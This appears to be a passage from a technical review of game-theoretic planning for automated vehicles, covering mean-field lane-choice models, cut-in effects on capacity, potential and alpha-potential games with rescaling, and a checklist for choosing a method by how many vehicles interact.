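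Festa and Göttlich tested the model on three lanes, each 25 units long. Each lane started with one cluster of cars that reached half the jam density at its centre, and the clusters were 2, 4 and 6 units from the start. The cars aimed to reach the far end by time 25. At first, cars changed lanes to thin out the clusters, which brought the density closer to a quarter of the jam density, where flow is highest. The lane whose cluster had started nearest the destination became the most crowded. About halfway through, the direction of switching reversed, and the cars then spread evenly across the lanes and arrived together at close to the jam density.

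This kind of model suits questions about large numbers of connected cars over several kilometres, such as how traffic should divide between lanes before a busy exit. It can't be used to choose a gap for a particular car. Cars in the model leave a lane wherever switching lowers their cost, and no equation requires the other lane to have room between two cars, so they could merge freely into the evenly spaced lane in the table above.

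The published equations also use the flow of traffic as a car's maximum speed. Flow is close to zero on an almost empty road, so a car there could hardly move. Dividing the flow by the density would give a more sensible maximum. Festa and Göttlich do not convert their solution into plans for individual cars, so the test does not measure epsilon.

They also leave open whether their equations always have a solution, and whether it is unique. Lane choice makes this harder to settle, because identical cars at the same place all face the same choice. Suppose two lanes are at 50 and 20 per cent of the jam density, $\rho_{\max}$ and $\kappa$ are both 1, and drivers expect these densities to last for two time units. Driving costs 2 per time unit in the crowded lane and 1.25 in the other, so switching reduces the driving cost by 1.5 and adds a cost of 1. But if every car in the crowded lane switched,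 the other lane would be at 70 per cent of the jam density, and each driver would have done better to stay.

At equilibrium, about 9.4 per cent of the cars in the crowded lane switch, at which point a car does equally well by switching or staying. Identical cars can produce this split by randomising. Bertucci (2017), in *Optimal stopping in mean field games, an obstacle problem approach*, finds that equilibria also require randomising in games where players choose when to stop. Festa and Göttlich's switching rule, however, gives the same instruction to every car at the same place in a lane.

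Randomising works less well with few cars. If ten cars each have a 9.4 per cent chance of switching lanes, there is a 37 per cent chance that none switches and a 24 per cent chance that two or more do.

Gong, Piccoli and Visconti (2020), in *Mean-field limit of a hybrid system for multi-lane multi-class traffic*, prove a mean-field limit for traffic in which drivers follow fixed rules and make no strategic choices. As the number of human drivers grows, their distribution over positions and speeds approaches the solution of an equation in which lane changes add or remove cars. But they first replace each driver's response to the car ahead with an average over all cars within a fixed distance ahead. The number of cars within that distance then grows with the total, which can't happen indefinitely on a real road. They model the automated cars individually, assuming there are only a few.

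### Three cars and two lanes

An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how much can depend on individual positions. A fast car (target speed 6) starts behind a slow car in the right lane, and a medium-speed car (target speed 3) is in the left lane. Each car controls its forward and sideways speed, and is penalized for missing its target speed, moving sideways, being between lanes, and being close to another car in the same lane. The penalty for sideways movement is about twice as large for the medium car as for the fast car, which makes the fast car more willing to change lanes.

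Hu and colleagues ran the experiment from two sets of starting positions, with the same cost functions and target speeds:

| Start | Slow car (right lane) | Fast car (right lane) | Medium car (left lane) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast car close behind | −4.5 | −6.5 | 0.5 | Fast car overtakes and returns to the right lane |
| Fast car further back | −3.0 | −10.5 | −3.5 | Fast car overtakes and stays left; medium car moves right |

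When the fast car starts close behind, it has enough room to overtake the slow car and return to the right lane in front of it. When it starts further back, returning to the right lane would put it too close to the slow car, so it stays in the left lane and catches up with the medium car. The medium car then moves to the right lane, because staying in front of the fast car carries a larger penalty than changing lanes.

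A density averaged over a stretch long enough to contain all three cars is the same in both cases, because each has two cars in the right lane and one in the left. Averaging over a shorter stretch would show that the medium car starts well ahead of the slow car in one case and almost beside it in the other. But a stretch that short would contain only one or two cars, so the result would describe individual positions instead of an average.

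Even a density that recorded every position exactly would not show which car is which. Suppose a fast car starts behind a slow one. If the two swapped places, the density in each lane would be the same, but the fast car would no longer need to overtake. A separate density for each target speed would distinguish the cars, but each density would then describe a single car.

A longer road with more cars doesn't help either. Suppose a road contains 1,000 of these three-car groups, far enough apart not to interact, and half start in one set of positions and half in the other. The road has 3,000 cars, but each interacts with only two others. If the medium cars know only the average density of the whole road, they can't tell whether to stay in the left lane or move over. Some would choose wrongly, and their losses would not shrink as the number of groups grew.

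It is less certain that the two outcomes are equilibria of the model. The strategies come from numerically minimising a function that tracks every car's cost, and the search can stop at a local minimum. The model also treats cars as points and caps the penalty for closeness. With the parameters that Hu and colleagues list, the fast car would incur a lower cost by driving straight through the slow car (at most about 3.5) than by changing lanes once (about 18, mostly from the penalty for being between lanes). Hu and colleagues measure exploitability in a different experiment but not in this one. The reported manoeuvres still make sense for real cars, which can't drive through one another, and the argument about density does not depend on the exact costs.

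### A mean-field planner with separate safety checks

Zheng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Mean Field Game for Interactive Decision-Making with Varied Stylish Multi-Vehicles*, report a lane-changing planner that had no collisions in any of their tests. It assigns a driving style to each vehicle, with seven parameters that include desired speed, reaction time and safety margin:

| Driving style | Desired speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Safety margin factor |
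|---|---|---|---|
| Super-aggressive | 35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Normal | 24 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Conservative | 16 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Each vehicle also has an influence that fades with distance along and across the road. The sum of these influences is an influence field, which represents the combined effect of the traffic on the controlled car. The range of the influence along the road depends on both drivers' styles. With the listed values, a conservative driver affects the controlled car over nearly three times the distance that a super-aggressive driver does. This may reflect the extra space conservative drivers keep, but it also means the field gives less warning of the most aggressive drivers.

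The planner solves a mean-field game, generates possible lane-change paths, and scores each path. Much of the protection against collisions comes from terms that involve individual vehicles. The game's safety cost adds a sum over the other vehicles to an average over the density. Each path's score uses the distance to each vehicle and the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. The planner also checks for collisions between vehicles, and the computing time for this check grows with the square of their number. The check is practical with 18 vehicles, which form only 153 pairs, but it brings back the pairwise calculations that a mean-field game is supposed to avoid.

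Zheng and colleagues report no test with these checks switched off, so the results can't show how much the mean field contributed to safety. Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom also co-wrote the Zheng paper, observe in *Mean Field Game-Based Interactive Trajectory Planning Using Physics-Inspired Unified Potential Fields* that most mean-field methods for driving either assume that all drivers behave alike or need additional safety supervision.

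Tian and colleagues instead combine risk and benefit in a single field, and report safe lane changes and overtaking without a separate safety module. Their proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that the cost is convex in position, so the cost halfway between two positions is never higher than the average of the costs at those positions. But a car that can pass another on the left or the right has two good options with a collision halfway between them, so a cost function that represents this choice can't be convex.

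Zheng and colleagues report no collisions, but they ran only nine tests: six combinations of driving styles for the cars in front and behind, two dense scenes, and one scene with recorded traffic. If each counts as one random trial, nine successes are consistent with a true collision rate as high as 28 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The abstract describes the dense scenes as having 15 vehicles, but the paper's tables list 18, including the controlled car. In both scenes, the smallest distance to another vehicle fell to about 8 metres, which the paper treats as the threshold for danger. In the harder scene, the controlled car spent many time steps in the danger range. That scene also starts with three other cars in the same lane, 35, 40 and 45 metres ahead of the controlled car. If these distances are to the cars' centres, cars 5 metres long would already be touching.

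The recorded traffic came from a motorway in California. The controlled car drove at 20 to 23 metres per second, while the recorded cars had been travelling at 2 to 10. The car behind the gap was 85 metres away on average, so there was usually plenty of room. Recorded cars can't react to a vehicle that was not there during the recording, so this test gives little evidence of how a real driver would respond to the lane change.

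Zheng and colleagues also state a theorem that no vehicle can save more than $\varepsilon_{\text{Nash}}$ by deviating. They say this amount depends on the solver's tolerance and on errors from dividing the road and time into a grid, but they include no term for the number of vehicles. The bound by Yardim and colleagues keeps its terms in $1/\sqrt N$ and $1/N$ even with a perfect solver, so a finer grid can't by itself justify a small epsilon for 18 vehicles.

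Their bound on collision probability has the same gap, because its approximation error depends only on the grid. In the dense scenes, one car uses the planner while the others have preset driving styles, so an epsilon-equilibrium guarantee would not apply.

### How cut-ins affect traffic flow

A vehicle's effect on its neighbours can matter for traffic as a whole if many vehicles act the same way. Song studies human drivers who cut in front of automated cars because they know these cars will brake. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's response. In a simulation of a single cut-in, the human driver accepted a gap of 12 metres in front of an automated car but wanted about 23 metres in front of another human, whom the driver expected not to yield.

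For gaps between 12 and 23 metres, the human driver therefore gains by cutting in front of an automated car. If a mean-field plan left gaps of this size, and the automated cars braked for anyone who entered them, the driver's gain from one cut-in would be a lower bound on epsilon. Adding more cars would not reduce this bound, because each driver would still have an automated car nearby to cut in front of.

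Song estimates the effect on traffic flow by multiplying three quantities: the share of gaps that allow an aggressive cut-in, the chance that a human driver meets an automated car, and how long each cut-in disturbs the traffic behind it. The result raises the density that drivers respond to, so they slow down as if the road were more crowded than it is. The flow simulations use a range of 10 to 30 metres for aggressive cut-ins, wider than the range from the single-manoeuvre simulation.

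The simulated road is 2 kilometres long, and cars change lanes on a 500-metre stretch of it. When half the cars are automated, the road's capacity falls from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles per hour, or roughly 7 per cent. In a separate simulation with light traffic, the density on that stretch rises by 18 per cent even though the inflow stays constant. When demand exceeds capacity, the queue reaches the start of the road after about 400 seconds, compared with 600 without strategic cut-ins.

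Capacity is lowest when about 45 per cent of the cars are automated, because human drivers then most often meet automated cars they can exploit. Capacity exceeds that of purely human traffic only when more than 85 per cent of the cars are automated.

These figures come from a model, not observed traffic, and they depend heavily on how long a cut-in disturbs the cars behind. Song assumes 20 seconds for a cut-in and 2 seconds for an ordinary lane change. The loss of capacity is about 1 per cent if the disturbance from a cut-in lasts 5 seconds and about 9 per cent if it lasts 25 seconds.

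The distribution of gaps also matters. Song calculates it from the density by assuming random spacing, and notes that a measured distribution could be used instead. In the earlier table, the share of gaps from 10 to 30 metres was zero, 38 or 100 per cent at the same density. So an average can describe the effect of many cut-ins on traffic flow, but only with information about gaps that the density does not contain.

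Song's results seem to conflict with the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that automating 30 per cent of the cars can stabilise traffic. At that share, human drivers in Song's model meet automated cars 84 per cent as often as they do at the peak, so cut-ins would already be common. In the mean-field game of Huang and colleagues, automated cars respond only to density and there are no lane changes, so nobody can cut in. Song's flow model, in turn, omits the smoothing effect of automated cars that look ahead. Whether a 30 per cent share helps or harms traffic would depend on which effect is larger, and neither model alone is enough to determine that.

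## What to use when only a few vehicles interact

If a vehicle's costs depend on only four or five others, a designer can model some or all of those vehicles individually, or keep the mean field and correct it. The options suit different numbers of vehicles and different kinds of interaction:

| Situation | Method | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to about five vehicles | Solve the finite game directly | No averaging error | The work grows very quickly |
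| Up to a few dozen vehicles with similar effects on one another | Minimise a potential or alpha-potential function | One optimisation, with a guarantee at any N | The guarantee weakens as effects become unequal |
| One open lane, where drivers respond only to vehicles ahead | Solve from front to back | Exact, with one problem per car | Fails on ring roads and when cars change lanes |
| A few close neighbours within a long stream | Model the neighbours individually and the rest as a field | The work does not grow with total traffic | The theory needs mild interactions |
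| Several kinds of vehicle, with many of each | Use one density per class | Captures differences between classes | Fewer vehicles in each average |
| A mean-field plan already exists | Improve it by best responses | Starts from a usable plan | May never settle |

Solving the game directly is the natural choice for the smallest groups. Liu and Liu's controller handled five vehicles at an intersection, and Imran and colleagues limit their planner to about three to five robots. Larger groups need some structure that makes the game easier to solve.

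### One function for all the vehicles

A potential function changes by exactly as much as a vehicle's own cost whenever that vehicle alone changes its driving. The two motorway cars, which prefer 30 and 20 metres per second, have one:

$$\Phi = (v_1-30)^2 + (v_2-20)^2 + (v_1-v_2)^2.$$

If the first car changes its speed, the middle term of $\Phi$ stays the same, and the other two terms are that car's own cost. The same holds for the second car, so at the minimum of $\Phi$ neither car can lower its cost by changing its speed alone. This minimum, at 26.7 and 23.3, is the Nash equilibrium that repeated best responses reached earlier. Full cooperation gave 26 and 24 because the total cost $J_1+J_2$ counts the shared term twice.

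Fabiani and Grammatico (2020), in *Multi-Vehicle Automated Driving as a Generalized Mixed-Integer Potential Game*, use this idea for motorway driving with lane changes. Each vehicle chooses its speed, acceleration, lane and indicators, and its cost depends only on how far it is from its own preferred speed and lane. Vehicles affect one another only through safety rules. Each must keep a distance that increases with speed and can't drive through a vehicle in the same lane. If two cars side by side signal to swap lanes, the one in the lower lane stays where it is. Because one vehicle's decision changes only its own cost, the sum of all the costs is an exact potential function.

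In the basic algorithm, one vehicle at a time may switch plans if doing so lowers its own objective by at least $\varepsilon$. Each switch lowers the potential by at least $\varepsilon$, and the potential can't fall forever, so the process ends at an epsilon-equilibrium. In a simulation of nine vehicles on three lanes, planning four 3-second steps ahead, the algorithm took 27 iterations at about 70 milliseconds per optimisation, or roughly 1.9 seconds in total.

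A vehicle might accept a penalty in exchange for a faster trip, so strict safety rules have an advantage over penalties. But strict rules also make the equilibrium depend on which vehicle moves first. If two vehicles compete for the same gap, the first to claim it keeps it, and the other can't gain by deviating because the rules forbid it to enter.

In a test with six vehicles, one car wanted to join a platoon that another wanted to leave. When the vehicles exchanged complete plans, the joining car slowed down and merged at the fourth step. When they exchanged only their next actions and replanned at every step, the joining car accelerated and took the departing car's place at the third step. Exchanging only the next actions needs less communication but guarantees safe decisions only for the next step. Both versions assume that every vehicle runs the algorithm and that messages arrive without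 delay or loss, which rules out ordinary human drivers.

### Unequal effects

A motorcyclist probably worries more about a nearby lorry than the lorry driver does about the motorcycle. Hu and colleagues allow for this by giving vehicle $i$ the cost

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \Big(f_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\lambda_{ij}K(x_i-x_j)\Big)dt + g_i\right].$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_i$ depend only on vehicle $i$'s own driving. $K$ is a bounded, symmetric penalty for closeness, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the weight vehicle $i$ gives to being close to vehicle $j$. If $\lambda_{ij}$ and $\lambda_{ji}$ differ, the game generally has no exact potential function, so Hu and colleagues use an approximate one.

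An alpha-potential function is a function $\Phi$ of everyone's strategies such that, when any one vehicle changes its strategy,

$$|\Delta J_i - \Delta\Phi| \le \alpha,$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the resulting change. At a minimum of $\Phi$, no change of strategy can lower $\Phi$, so $\Delta\Phi$ is at least zero. $\Delta J_i$ is then at least $-\alpha$, which means that no vehicle can save more than $\alpha$ by deviating. A minimiser is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = \alpha$.

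To construct $\Phi$, Hu and colleagues add up the vehicles' own costs and count each pair's closeness penalty once, with the average of the two weights:

$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \Big(\sum_i f_i + \sum_{i<j}\frac{\lambda_{ij}+\lambda_{ji}}{2}K(x_i-x_j)\Big)dt + \sum_i g_i\right].$$

When vehicle $i$ deviates, its own terms change equally in $J_i$ and $\Phi$. The only mismatch comes from the weights, which differ by $(\lambda_{ij}-\lambda_{ji})/2$ for each neighbour $j$. If $\|K\|$ is the largest absolute value of $K$, the total closeness penalty for a pair, before weighting, can change by at most $2T\|K\|$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the neighbours gives

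$$\alpha \le T\|K\|\max_i\sum_{j\ne i}|\lambda_{ij}-\lambda_{ji}|.$$

(If $K$ is never negative, the penalty can change by at most $T\|K\|$, and the bound halves.)

The bound measures asymmetry, so it can be useful without a large number of vehicles, whereas the mean-field bound was useful on a small model road only with millions of cars. Adding vehicles can make the asymmetry bound worse. If $\|K\|$ is 1 and the two weights in every pair differ by 0.2, the bound is 0.2 per unit of time for two vehicles, 0.8 for five and 9.8 for fifty.

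Differences in $f_i$ and $g_i$ do not affect the bound. In another of Hu and colleagues' simulations, eight vehicles met at an intersection, and those on the major road had priority because their penalty for missing their target speed was 30 times as large. They kept close to that speed, while the following vehicles on the minor road waited. Both vehicles in each pair had the same closeness penalty, so this game has an exact potential function despite the difference in speed penalties.

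### Two cars and one gap

Suppose two cars can each take the same gap or give it up. If both take it, the closeness penalty is 1 for one unit of time, and otherwise it is zero. This penalty has a weight of 1.2 for the first car and 1.0 for the second. Giving up the gap carries a separate penalty of 1.15 for the first car and 1.05 for the second.

| Who takes the gap | Cost to first car | Cost to second car | $\Phi$ | Rescaled $\Phi$ |
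|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| First car only | 0 | 1.05 | **1.05** | 1.26 |
| Second car only | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 | **1.15** |
| Neither | 1.15 | 1.05 | 2.20 | 2.41 |

$\Phi$ is lowest when only the first car takes the gap. This is not an exact equilibrium, because the second car could lower its cost from 1.05 to 1.00 by taking the gap too. Its saving of 0.05 is within both the bound of 0.2 and the halved bound of 0.1.

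Rescaling removes this error. It multiplies each vehicle's cost by a positive number $p_i$, which, like switching from euros to cents, changes no one's best response. Multiplying the second car's cost by 1.2 makes both weights 1.2. The new potential is lowest when only the second car takes the gap, and neither car can then gain by deviating.

The exact equilibrium has a slightly higher total cost, 1.15 compared with 1.05. For these scaling factors, Hu and colleagues' general result guarantees a total cost of at most 2.2 times the lowest possible.

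### When rescaling is exact

For any positive scaling factors, minimising the rescaled potential gives an epsilon-equilibrium with

$$\alpha(p) \le T\|K\|\max_i\sum_{j\ne i}\Big|\lambda_{ij}-\frac{p_j}{p_i}\lambda_{ji}\Big|.$$

Only the ratio of two vehicles' factors matters. The bound is zero if $p_i\lambda_{ij}=p_j\lambda_{ji}$ for every pair. Hu and colleagues prove that such factors exist exactly when two conditions hold: if one vehicle ignores another, the other ignores it too, and the product of the weights around any closed loop of vehicles is the same in both directions.

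With two vehicles whose objectives both depend on how close they are to each other, rescaling is always exact. With more vehicles, it is exact if each weight is one vehicle's sensitivity multiplied by the other's influence, $\lambda_{ij}=\gamma_i\tau_j$. The rescaling factors are then $p_i=\tau_i/\gamma_i$.

This can fail in a loop of three cars. Suppose the first gives a weight of 1.2 to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, while every weight in the other direction is 1.0. The products of the weights around the loop are 1.728 in one direction and 1 in the other. With $\|K\|=1$, the bound is 0.4 per unit of time, and no choice of factors lowers it.

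Hu and colleagues find the best factors by bisection. The algorithm tries a value for the bound, checks by linear programming whether any factors achieve it, and then tries a higher or lower value. Each step halves the range left to search. If each vehicle has only a few neighbours, the size of the linear program grows only linearly with the number of vehicles.

### The nine-vehicle test

Hu and colleagues tested rescaling on three large, three medium and three small vehicles. Each vehicle controlled its speed, starting at position −1 and aiming for position 1. Large vehicles strongly influenced others but were not very sensitive to them, while the reverse was true of small vehicles. Small random changes to the weights ensured that rescaling could not be exact.

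The simulation then computed each vehicle's best response. Relative exploitability is the amount a vehicle could save, as a percentage of its own cost:

| Vehicles | Relative exploitability before | After | Largest saving before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 12.6% to 64.7% | 0.2% to 0.9% | 3.45 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 18.7% to 23.2% | 0.9% to 1.6% | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Small | Under 0.01% to 3.6% | 1.0% to 3.7% | 0.41 | 0.33 |

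The smallest valid epsilon fell from 3.45 to 0.33. Two of the small vehicles could save more after rescaling than before, but none could save as much as 4 per cent.

The large errors before rescaling come from averaging very different weights. Before the random changes, the first large vehicle's weight on closeness to one of the small vehicles was about 0.06, while that small vehicle's weight on closeness to the large one was about 18. The original potential uses the average, about 9, so it makes the large vehicle move out of the way as if its weight were about 150 times its actual value. The theoretical bound for these weights is about 91 per unit of time, which is too large to be very informative about a game where the vehicles' total costs ranged from about 1.5 to 16.

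The guarantee applies to a minimum of the potential, but Hu and colleagues search for one by training neural networks, and training can stop at a local minimum. They leave the convergence of this training to later work. But the search does not have to find the global minimum. If no vehicle acting alone can lower $\Phi$ by more than $\eta$, none can gain more than $\alpha+\eta$ by acting alone, so best-response tests like the one above can also detect poor training.

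The simulated cases are small, and the largest had 30 vehicles moving along a line. Their paths looked orderly and the potential fell steadily during training, but Hu and colleagues did not report exploitability for that run.

They also assume that the costs and weights are known. An engineer can specify these for automated vehicles but would have to estimate them for human drivers, and an error in the weights leads to the wrong scaling factors. Each vehicle's strategy, including any deviation, depends only on time and that vehicle's own state, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who watches the neighbours and reacts. Hu and colleagues list estimation errors, local information and strict safety constraints as future work.

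### Following the car in front

In ordinary car-following, a driver responds to the car ahead, whose driver may ignore everyone behind. Hu and colleagues do not analyse this case. The argument here is newly derived from their bound and is not a published result.

Let the follower give closeness a weight of $\lambda$ and the leader a weight of zero. The follower's term in the rescaled bound is

$$\Big|\lambda - \frac{p_L}{p_F}\cdot 0\Big| = \lambda,$$

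whatever the scaling factors are. The bound therefore never falls below $T\|K\|\lambda$. Making $p_L$ very large protects the leader from having to accommodate the follower. But the potential still uses the average of $\lambda$ and zero, so the follower plans as if closeness mattered only half as much as it does.

On an open single lane without overtaking, a simpler method gives an exact Nash equilibrium for any number of cars. A car's cost does not depend on the cars behind it, so the first car finds its best plan by solving an ordinary optimal control problem. The second car then finds its best response to the first car's plan, the third responds to the two ahead of it, and so on to the back. Later calculations never give a car a reason to change its plan, so every plan is a best response to the rest.

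The motorway pair shows the difference. Suppose the car that prefers 30 metres per second is in front and no longer cares about the difference in speed, while the car behind still does:

| Method | Leader (m/s) | Follower (m/s) | Leader can save | Follower can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential with average weights | 27.5 | 22.5 | 6.25 | 3.1 |
| Same, with a very large $p_L$ | 30 | 23.3 | 0 | 5.6 |
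| Front to back | 30 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The best scaling factors in between still let each car save about 3.6.

Solving from front to back requires one optimisation per car, with no repeated sweeps. Numerical errors do not build up along the line. If the cost of each plan is at most $\eta$ above that of the best response to the actual plans ahead, the result is an epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon=\eta$. If a human drives the front car, the first optimisation is unnecessary, but the cars behind need a prediction of what that driver will do.

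The method needs a first car, so it does not work on a ring road unless some gap is long enough that the driver behind it can ignore the car ahead. It also fails if drivers care about being tailgated, or if a driver changing lanes has to consider the vehicle behind the gap. One version of Fabiani and Grammatico's algorithm also takes the vehicles from front to back, but it repeats the sweep because their safety distance applies to vehicles behind as well as ahead, and because cars change lanes.

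### Near neighbours and a distant field

A car in a long stream of traffic may need exact information about its neighbours but only a rough forecast for the rest of the road. One way to combine individuals with a mean field is a major-minor game, in which one influential player faces a crowd of minor players. *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications* (2026) explains that the minor players face an ordinary mean-field game once the major player's strategy is fixed, but the major player must allow for how its own decisions change the mean field.

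This would suit a slow lorry that holds up a whole road, or a traffic authority that sets speed limits. It is a poor model of ordinary neighbours, because each driver has a different car in front, and the minor players still respond to one another only through an average. Laurière knows of no numerical method for general major-minor games in continuous time and space, although there is one for games with discrete time and finitely many states.

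Games on graphs fit local interaction better. Each vehicle is a point, and a line joins each pair that interact directly. Graphon games, which Laurière also reviews, are a mean-field version for dense graphs, where each player interacts with a fixed share of the population. They do not suit a road where each car has four neighbours, because those four become a vanishing share of the traffic as it grows. *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs* (2020) also covers sparse graphs like this one, and derives a nearly explicit equilibrium for graphs that look the same from every point, such as a ring of cars.

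Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, prove that distant players matter very little when each player responds weakly enough to the average action of its direct neighbours. If that average changes by some amount, the player's best response must change by at most $\rho$ times that amount, with $\rho$ below one. An effect that passes through $k$ neighbours then shrinks to at most $\rho^k$ of its original size. One can therefore solve a small game around each player, out to $k$ steps, and keep only the central player's action. Together these actions form an epsilon-equilibrium of the whole game, and epsilon is proportional to $\rho^k$ however many players there are.

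Suppose each car in a lane chooses a speed halfway between its preferred speed and the average speed of the cars directly ahead and behind, so that $\rho$ is one half. With speeds of up to 30 metres per second, the bound on the error in a car's speed is $60\times 0.5^k$ metres per second, where $k$ is the number of cars counted on each side. Counting six cars on each side brings the bound below 1 metre per second. If matching the neighbours mattered nine times as much as the preferred speed, $\rho$ would be 0.9, and the same accuracy would take 39 cars on each side.

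A mean field can make the local game much smaller by supplying the speeds of the cars at its edge. Neuman and Tuschmann's truncated game leaves out the cars beyond the edge, which in this example is equivalent to setting their speeds to zero. But they also prove that the solution inside is exact if the outermost cars have their true equilibrium speeds. Their argument extends to approximate speeds, since an error of $e$ in the speeds of cars $k$ places away causes an error of at most $\rho^k e$ at the centre. If a mean-field model predicts the speeds of the cars three places away to within 3 metres per second, and $\rho$ is one half, the error for the central car is at most 0.4 metres per second. The local game then has only five unknown speeds.

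These results hold only if each player's cost is strongly convex in its own action, which gives it a single best response that changes gradually. Matching speeds meets this condition, but choosing whether to pass on the left or the right does not. The theory also assumes that a car always has the same neighbours and weights them equally, but lane changes give a car new neighbours. A designer could still solve a small game with the field speed at its edges, but would have to measure the result's epsilon.

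### Classes and best responses

Splitting vehicles into classes helps when the vehicles differ, but not when there are few of them. Laurière explains that in the limit of infinitely many vehicles, a vehicle's class can be treated as part of its state. The game is then an ordinary mean-field game, and the approximation still needs many vehicles in each class.

The mean-field solution can also serve as a starting point. Machtalay and colleagues already compute a best response for each vehicle to measure its possible saving. A planner could then switch the vehicle with the largest saving to its best response, and repeat. The vehicles should be updated one at a time, because if ten vehicles share the same plan and all respond at once, they may all move to the same new position.

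Without a potential function, this process can cycle forever. With an alpha-potential function that is bounded below, it must stop if a vehicle changes its plan only when it saves at least $\alpha+\delta$, for a fixed $\delta>0$, because each change lowers the potential by at least $\delta$. When the process stops, no vehicle can save $\alpha+\delta$ or more by changing its plan, provided that the best-response search doesn't miss a plan that would save that much.

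### Choosing a method

1. Count the vehicles that can noticeably change one vehicle's cost within the planning horizon, not all those on the road.
2. If that count is in the hundreds, use a mean-field game, with separate classes only if each has many vehicles.
3. If traffic is in one open lane and drivers respond only to vehicles ahead, solve from front to back.
4. If about five vehicles or fewer interact, solve the finite game directly.
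5. For a larger group, write down how strongly each vehicle affects each other one. Use an exact potential function if the effects are equal in both directions, or if vehicles interact only through shared safety rules. Otherwise, rescale and calculate $\alpha$.
6. If the group is part of a long stream, solve for the nearest vehicles individually and take the speeds at the edge from a mean-field model.
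7. Compute every vehicle's best response to the finished plans. Compare the largest saving with the cost of a clearly bad plan, and if it is too large, improve the plans one vehicle at a time.
8. Check the smallest gap between vehicles separately, and repeat both tests after adding any safety controller.
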